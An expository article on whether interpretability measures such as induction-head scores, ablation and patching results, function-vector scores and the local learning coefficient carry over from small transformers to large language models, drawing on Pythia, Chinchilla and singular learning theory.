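# Whether interpretability measures of internal structure carry over from small transformers to larger language models

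## What is measured inside a transformer, and what carrying over would mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers, and no engineer decides what procedures the network will carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those procedures by looking inside the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

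Some of this research studies the finished network, and some studies how it forms. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this difference to the one between anatomy and embryology. To study how a network forms, researchers need numerical measures that they can compute repeatedly during training and that change when internal structure appears. Some measures record how much the predictions depend on a single part of the network. The local learning coefficient describes how much room the trained parameters have to move before the predictions get worse, and susceptibilities describe how such quantities change when some of the data get more weight.

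Researchers developed most of these measures on transformers with a few million parameters, or on even simpler ones. Elhage and colleagues started with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers (explained below), at a time when OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers and included MLPs. Researchers can check an interpretation by hand in a model that small, but usually not in one with ten billion parameters, so their trust in a measurement from the larger model rests largely on what the same measurement meant in the small one.

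### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and the network keeps one vector for each position in the text. Every layer computes something and adds it to these vectors. At any depth, then, the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have contributed, a running total that the field calls the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ, apart from a rescaling step, as

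$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h_\ell$ the stream leaving it.

The attention term moves information between positions. It is itself a sum, over several attention heads that work side by side. At position $t$ a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position $s$ up to $t$. The comparison yields a weight

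$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

in which $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then mixes value vectors from all those positions in these proportions and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at $t$. The restriction to positions up to $t$ is what makes the model "decoder-only", the usual design for language models. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies it back down.

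After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions. The loss at a single position is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and rises to ln 4, about 1.39, if that probability was one quarter.

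The parameters are the entries of all these matrices. A component is one attention head or one MLP layer together with its parameters, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). Training starts from random parameters. Each step computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Researchers can later load each checkpoint as a working model and apply the same measure to all of them, but they will miss anything that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints.

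### Circuits, and how ablation and patching test them

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. The connections run through the residual stream, where later components can read what earlier ones added. A proposed circuit is a causal claim, so the obvious test is to interfere with its components or connections.

Ablation removes or replaces a component's output and measures how much the predictions change. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Zero has no special meaning to the rest of the network (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), so some researchers substitute the component's average output over a dataset. Neither version separates the different kinds of information a component may contribute. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model uses the facts that the text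 is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablating a component that bears on any of these worsens the prediction.

Patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share the same language and form, so patching a component that deals only with those does not shift the logits. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

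The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting outputs from a working prompt into a spoiled one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C acts only when both A and B deliver the right signal. Restoring A alone then has no effect, but damaging A alone breaks the computation. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A alone works and damaging A alone has no effect. Real transformers contain the second arrangement in the form of backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. A small ablation effect can therefore mean either that a component contributes little or that another component compensates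 for its loss.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit continues a repeated sequence. Given tokens "A B … A", it raises the probability of "B". For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The circuit uses two heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head copies in information about the preceding token, so the position holding "B" also carries the information that "A" came before it. When "A" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches this information, attends to the position of "B" and copies "B" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot contain this circuit because the induction head depends on the earlier head's output.

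Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the definition into a behavioural test. They gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that memorised facts about language could not help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. They defined the heads by behaviour because analysing the weights directly, as earlier work had done in two-layer models, becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. The evidence for calling a head an induction head is therefore stronger in a toy transformer, where someone has traced the mechanism through the matrices, than in a large one, where the head has only been tested for its behaviour.

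Ablation can supply part of what is missing. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences from context. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy. The largest lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect on any of the three models, which rules out the number of heads removed as the explanation.

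### The Pythia models and the supply of checkpoints

A fair comparison across sizes needs models that differ in little besides size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of models for this purpose. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. For each version of the dataset, all sizes saw the same data in the same order. Every training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. The early checkpoints give a detailed view of the start of training, when much changes quickly, while the later ones are about 2.1 billion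 tokens apart. Later additions extended the family down to 14 million parameters, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses nine training runs with different random starting points at each of four sizes up to 410 million.

Size is still not the only thing that varies. The learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, falls from 0.001 in the smallest of the original models to 0.00012 in the largest. The components change too, as one can work out from the published dimensions:

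| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Components | Weights in one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 54 | 0.13 million |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 156 | 0.20 million |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 408 | 0.26 million |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 144 | 2.1 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 408 | 1.0 million |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 0.82 million |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 2.1 million |
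| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,476 | 2.6 million |

Pythia-1B has fewer components than Pythia-160M, and each of its heads is about ten times as large. One of those heads has about 70% as many weights as an entire toy transformer of three million parameters. Because component size varies between models, a measure taken per component may shift between model sizes for that reason alone. Pythia's records also have flaws. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left Pythia-2.8B out of its results because of a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the order of the data.

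Few other model families offer checkpoints comparable to Pythia's. When Pythia appeared, the GPT-Neo models came with at least 30 checkpoints each, BLOOM with eight and OPT with two. Many developers publish only the final weights, which are enough for an ablation in the finished model but don't show how it changed during training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases. Of the 27 that it classed as open-weight, none met its criterion for access to the training code, and none disclosed enough to reproduce the data. There are important exceptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from each major stage of training, a much coarser record.

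Researchers therefore choose models according to which checkpoints are available. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) relies on Pythia and omits the earlier OLMo models because some of their checkpoints were missing at the time. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose models with public and fairly dense checkpoints, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They sampled about twenty checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens, tens of billions of tokens apart. That spacing was enough to rank skills by when they appear, but it would be too sparse for watching an induction head form, since by Trott's reading of earlier work several specialised circuits begin forming after only 2 to 10 billion tokens.

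### Four questions in one

Whether a measure "carries over" to large models involves at least four questions: whether the method can be run on them, whether its number still means the same thing, whether large models contain the same structures, and whether a finding in a small model predicts one in a large model.

The same method can be run on a larger model, but it takes much longer. Suppose a laboratory needs ten minutes to ablate (zero) each component of Pythia-70M in turn and record the loss on a fixed set of texts. Pythia-12B has 27 times as many components, and each pass through it takes a few hundred times the computation, so the same job would take about seven weeks on the same hardware, for just one of 154 checkpoints. The laboratory could sample components or replace the ablation with a faster approximation, but it would then be running a somewhat different method.

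A method can also run without trouble on a larger model but return a number whose meaning has changed. Suppose that in a three-million-parameter model, every head whose ablation barely changes the loss turns out, on inspection, to do nothing. The researchers adopt the rule that a head with a small effect is unused. In a large model they find a head with the same tiny effect, but three other heads can do its job when it is removed, and ablating all four together wrecks the model's ability to repeat a name. Both measurements were correct, but the rule for interpreting them failed in the large model, and the researchers couldn't have detected this from the effect size alone.

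A measure can remain sound in a larger model even if the structure it detects is absent there. For example, a small transformer might close brackets with a five-head circuit, while a larger one closes them just as accurately through its MLP layers, with no such heads. A sound measure would correctly show that the larger model lacks the circuit. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as the same circuit in two models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott suggests that components could be matched if they perform the same function, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, stand in the same relation to other components, or correspond to similar regions among the weights. These criteria can give different answers. In the Pythia runs that Trott examined, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 steps at every model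 size, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

Prediction is of most practical interest because a developer could have a forecast before the large model exists. Suppose a head that closes quotation marks forms at three billion tokens in every model between 10 and 100 million parameters, and researchers forecast the same for a model of 10 billion. If the head instead forms at forty billion tokens, the forecast has failed, even though the structure is there and the measure detected it correctly. A forecast can also succeed without an understanding of the model's internal structure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a curve fitted to earlier training runs may forecast a property correctly even if nobody knows what causes it. The well-established forecasts of a model's final loss from its size and computing budget require no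 knowledge of any circuit.

Some properties of larger models can't be extrapolated from small ones because they barely appear there. In the original Pythia experiments, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to answer questions more accurately after training step 65,000 when the questions' terms were common in the training data. This correlation was largely absent from the smaller models, which were trained on the same text in the same order.

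## Induction heads and the first comparisons across model sizes, from 2022

The first large attempt to apply one measure to transformers of very different sizes was a study of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and a "full-scale" series of six models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The researchers hypothesized that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, with no change to its parameters.

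### A score for a head and a score for a model

The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head pays to the token that an induction head ought to attend to. The researcher feeds the model a run of random tokens and then the same run again. If each copy is N tokens long, the k-th token of the second copy stands at position N + k. It last appeared at position k, and the token that followed it then sits at k + 1. Write $A_{i,j}$ for the weight that the head gives to position j while the model processes position i. The score, in the form used in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), is

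$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. Olsson and colleagues averaged the score over ten sequences, each made of four copies of a string of 25 random tokens.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it then adds to the residual stream. The researchers therefore also computed a copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises when the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. An induction head must both match prefixes and copy. In the full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, so a researcher using only the first score would wrongly count them as induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces mechanisms back to the training examples that promote them, a probe based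 on prefix matching alone also did worse at finding those examples than a probe covering the whole head.

The second main measure, the in-context learning score, describes the whole model:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss at the i-th token of a text, averaged over 10,000 texts. The score is negative if the model predicts better late in a text than early. A gap of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

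Olsson and colleagues could check the head scores against the weight matrices in the small attention-only models, where the two agreed well, but they had no such check for the full-scale models.

### An abrupt change early in training

Every model with more than one layer went through the same sudden change during training, while the one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not. Up to about 2.5 billion training tokens, the gap in loss between early and late tokens was below 0.15 nats. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The small models changed a little earlier, between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

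Individual predictions changed as expected if the model had started copying earlier text. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the model was much better after the change at completing a repeated "The Dursleys". It was also worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They gave each head a trainable parameter α that blends the key vector at each position with the one before it:

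$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. A head in such a model can find "the position after the last A" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with it developed in-context learning sooner than unaltered two-layer models.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. The researchers removed heads one at a time across the snapshots of the small models, holding all attention patterns fixed. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP layer may use two heads but still work reasonably well with only one of them.

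### Strong evidence in small models, weaker evidence in large ones

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

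"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models. It estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters N as about $N^{1.33}$, so a full set would take about ten thousand times as much compute at 13 billion parameters as at 13 million. The paper also uses only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, taken at doubling intervals, compared with 200 of each small one. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans just one doubling, so induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared at noticeably different times in a large model and still have seemed to appear together.

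For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only an argument from continuity. All their measurements looked alike from the smallest models to the largest, and they asked how the mechanism could change without affecting any of them. They also suggested one way this could happen. The abrupt change during training may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. A large model has enough heads to form other circuits at the same time, and those circuits could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

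"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a puzzle that also weakens its argument. The in-context learning score is nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model predicts better at every position. The larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score cancels this out because it is the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500. The score would therefore look constant across sizes even if the mechanism changed.

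The causal evidence thus came from small models that nobody would use in practice, while the evidence for the larger models people cared about consisted of correlations and an analogy. Whether a measure still measures the same thing in a large model was then a practical question, and answering it required intervening in one.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects, to study how the model turns knowledge of the right answer into the right letter.

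Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not reliably pick the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 68% on letters. The smaller models did no better than chance even when the question only asked which option matched a given word. The researchers therefore had no small model in which to work out the circuit first.

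The existing methods still ran. The simplest of them, logit attribution, relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Once the final rescaling factor (RMS) is fixed, a component with output f changes the logits by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\,W_U f$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. A single pass through the model yields this number for all 5,200 components at once, which avoids the cost that had kept Olsson and colleagues from ablating their large models. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, made up 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues then patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, and this recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

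Researchers sorted Chinchilla's attention heads into loose groups by inspecting their attention patterns. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it into the prediction. Earlier heads gather information from the answer's text and bring it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to choose among the letters. An induction-like circuit would instead have attended to the text of the right answer and picked up the letter there.

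Establishing what these heads compute was much harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. The compressed keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, which suggested a code for "nth item in a list". Such a code should not depend on the labels, so the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters. With these labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Evidently the code is partly general and partly tied to the letters A to D. Tests with digits as labels were inconclusive because Chinchilla itself did poorly on them.

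The patching results also had gaps. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, though they suspected that later parts of the network reduce logits that are too strong. They described their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". Their experiment shows that the methods can be run at this size, which was the first of the four questions about transfer. It doesn't show whether a head's score means the same in Chinchilla as in a small model, since no small model did the task, and it covers a finished model rather than one in training.

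### Function-vector heads

Work on few-shot learning, where a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples, raised a different problem for explanations based on induction heads. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a capable model continues with "slow". A head that copies earlier tokens cannot supply this answer, because "slow" does not appear in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. They called it a function vector, and the heads that carry it are function-vector (FV) heads. In the version used by *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), the vector for a prompt p is the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token:

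$$v(p) = \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{FV heads}} a(p)$$

The researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no examples. If the vector encodes the task, the model performs it, for example by completing "fast:" with "slow".

To find these heads, one takes a few-shot prompt and shuffles its answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything. Then one replaces a single head's output with its average output $\bar a^{\,t}$ over proper prompts for task t, and records how much the probability of the correct answer y recovers:

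$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

In this formula, $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ gives the model's probabilities. The FV score involves an intervention, whereas the prefix-matching score only records attention.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in twelve models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still correlated, and a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

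Earlier ablations had not accounted for this correlation. According to Yin and Steinhardt, studies such as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) credited induction heads with effects that came from both kinds of head. To separate these effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads while keeping the top 2% of FV heads, and then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in every prompt.

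In the models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads hurt it badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in Pythia-70M, and the difference in their effects widened as models grew.

They obtained a different result when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more to this difference than FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. One paper uses "in-context learning" to mean a difference in loss along a text, and the other uses it to mean accuracy on demonstrated tasks. Different heads support the two, so the papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

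FV heads thus matter more to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but prefix-matching scores were similar at every size and FV scores followed no clear trend. This matters for the argument from continuity because the role of induction heads changed across these models while their scores stayed level. FV scores also seemed to depend on the dimensions of the heads. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have large heads for models of their size, and very low in Pythia-70M, perhaps because that model is too small to form FV heads.

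Two facts limit what can be concluded from this result. The exclusion covers only the top 2% of each kind, so many of the FV heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed still had fairly high induction scores. Larger models also still rely mainly on induction heads for tasks that can be solved by looking up what followed an earlier token, such as the synthetic sequences in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

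Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Many heads that became FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. They saw no head change in the opposite direction. FV heads generally appeared at around step 16,000, compared with step 1,000 for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps heads learn the more abstract FV mechanism. They also consider that these heads might perform both functions throughout, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. However, removing FV heads without notable induction scores still greatly reduces performance, which is evidence against the second explanation.

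### A repetition in newly trained models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated these ablations on models they had trained themselves. Their main comparison was between three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design, trained on the same data in the same order and using the same computation per prediction. One is an ordinary transformer. The second grew from four layers to 36 during training by duplicating blocks of layers. The third runs one block of layers twice in every pass. In all three, as in the earlier results, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

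How much a model depended on its induction heads varied with how the researchers had built it. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of these heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. Part of the reason in the grown model is that ten of the twelve heads with the highest final prefix-matching scores descend from just two heads in the original four-layer network. The looped model's top heads finished training with prefix-matching scores close to those in the ordinary model, yet the looped model depended more on its induction heads. The link between a head's score and its importance can therefore differ between models of the same size.

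Kapl and colleagues trained models at three scales, but the largest also differed from the others in its data, tokenizer and context length, so differences between its results and theirs may not be due to size alone.

### What an induction score would leave out

If Yin and Steinhardt are right, the heads that matter most for few-shot tasks form after a large model's prefix-matching scores have risen and leveled off. A researcher who tracked only those scores during training would conclude too early that the machinery for in-context learning was complete. Some of the later heads develop from induction heads whose scores then fall, which the researcher could mistake for decay. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise describes two further stages after the induction change. The heads that retrieve answers in that circuit are a kind of induction head, but they match an item's class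 rather than the token itself.

Larger models contain several heads related to induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spread over several tokens. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Certain heads each pass along a different piece of the operation "add one", and the researchers found signs of the same mechanism in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A test built from random tokens can't reveal either behavior, because random tokens have no meaning and define no operation, but it may still identify these heads as induction heads. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends to the matching word across English, French and German. Its copying score was only 0.20.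 Its prefix-matching score of 0.85 correctly identified it as an induction head but did not show that it helps with translation.

Even literal copying involves more heads than the score picks out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads by how their weights connect. It found that five heads identified as induction heads by a behavioural test accounted for only 60.8% of the model's gain from induction. Removing any one of the other heads in their group had almost no effect, but those heads contained redundant mechanisms for the same task. The group remained important in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, although in the larger ones a group could include more than half the heads in a layer, which makes the grouping imprecise. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that induction scores in Pythia-14M mostly changed in the same direction across heads, whereas in Pythia-160M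 some heads weakened while others strengthened to compensate.

These omissions matter for other measures too, because researchers have tested those measures against induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, studies a small transformer in which prefix-matching scores had identified two induction heads, and its susceptibilities recover the circuit around them. That is a good test in a model where those two heads and their partners are most of what there is to find. In a model with billions of parameters, a new measure could match the prefix-matching score perfectly and still miss the heads that few-shot learning mainly depends on.

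## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

A prefix-matching score detects only heads with the attention pattern the researcher chose to look for. To follow a model through training without knowing which circuits will form, researchers need a measure that does not require them to specify a mechanism. Some turned to the shape of the loss around the trained parameters, which describes how far, and in how many ways, the parameters can change before the predictions get worse. A computation that requires precise values for many parameters leaves much less room for change than one that uses few parameters.

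### Why parameter counts and curvature fall short

Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the number of parameters, the classical statistical measure of a model's complexity, fails for neural networks. Engineers can delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of accuracy, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how much the network has learned.

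Another possible measure of a network's complexity is curvature, which describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of a minimum. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima correspond to simple networks. But curvature can change when the network's behaviour does not. For example, doubling the weights that produce an attention head's queries and halving those that produce its keys leaves the attention pattern the same, but makes the loss steeper in some directions and flatter in others. A trained network also has many directions with no curvature, so the determinant of its curvature matrix is zero. The standard formula for the complexity of a minimum uses the logarithm of this determinant and is therefore undefined.

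Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with his students and collaborators over more than twenty years, deals with singular statistical models. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small parameter change has a measurable effect on those predictions (technically, the Fisher information matrix has no zero direction). All other models are singular, including neural networks. Many standard theorems of statistics hold only for regular models.

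In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet distinguishes two kinds of freedom in a network's parameters. Rescalings like the one above exist whatever the network has learned, and he considers them fairly dull. Other freedoms depend on the solution the network has found. These make the theory interesting for interpretability, because a change in them during training could indicate a change in what the network computes.

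### The volume law

Take a local minimum of the loss and allow the loss to rise by a small amount ε. The nearby parameter settings that stay within this allowance fill a region of some volume. If the allowance shrinks, the region shrinks too, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, states how fast. If halving the allowance halves the volume, λ is 1. If halving it divides the volume by four, λ is 2. In symbols, for small ε,

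$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The constant c depends on how steep the loss is. The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out.

Watanabe established this law for a model's best parameters overall, using a theorem from algebraic geometry that lets one rewrite even a very complicated function as a product of powers in suitable coordinates. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the definition to any local minimum and proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Rescaling queries and keys therefore leaves it unchanged.

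One can also read λ as an amount of information. When m is 1, halving an already small allowance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying a point in the smaller region takes λ more bits. At λ = 10, the volume falls by a factor of 1,024. A low λ means the parameters are highly redundant, since many nearby settings do almost equally well.

### Small cases

With one parameter u and the loss u², the loss is below ε between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. With d parameters and a loss that is the sum of their squares, the region is a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so λ = d/2, as it is for every regular model with d parameters. The steepness of the loss does not affect λ. If the loss is 0.01u² instead of u², the interval is ten times as long at every ε, but its length is still proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$.

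Ji and colleagues use the loss (u + v)² as an illustration. It depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length hardly depends on ε, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ is flatter near the minimum than one in which it rises as u². The condition u⁴ < ε gives an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the direction adds 1/4 to λ. An unused direction adds 0 because the length of its interval doesn't depend on ε. These contributions can be summed whenever the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters. Murfet's example in the interview has ten parameters but only eight squares in the loss, each adding 1/2, so λ = 4.

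Products follow another rule. The loss u²v² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its low-loss region has the shape of a cross. Within the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, the region's area is

$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For u²v⁴, Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4, the smaller of the values that the two factors would have alone. At the centre of the cross, u²v² has no curvature in any direction. Curvature cannot distinguish this pair of parameters from a pair that the model never uses, but λ can.

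None of this makes λ a measure of how complicated a task is. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)\,f_2(x)$$

Here $f_1$ is a very simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and λ is only 1/16, since a small change in w barely changes $w^8$. At w = 1 it computes the simple function, and λ is 1/2. They call the example contrived, and think λ may depend less on the model in real networks. The example still matters for comparisons across sizes, since two transformers could compute the same function but have different values of λ only because their parameters enter the computation differently.

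### What λ has to do with learning

In Bayesian statistics, λ helps determine which solutions the data favour. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises it as examples arrive. After n examples, the total probability near a local minimum w* is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

and $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. The learner thus favours solutions with a low loss and a low λ, and the loss counts for more as n grows.

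Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is lower by 10. A Bayesian learner favors the simpler solution until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples, and then favors the more accurate one. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. The theory predicts that the learner will go through several of them, each raising λ and lowering the loss.

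*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same terms in λ and m from data compression. A sender transmits a description of the model, then the data encoded using that model. The message is longer than one using the best possible code for the data by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a term that does not grow with n. In a regular model, the first term is the classical (d/2) log n.

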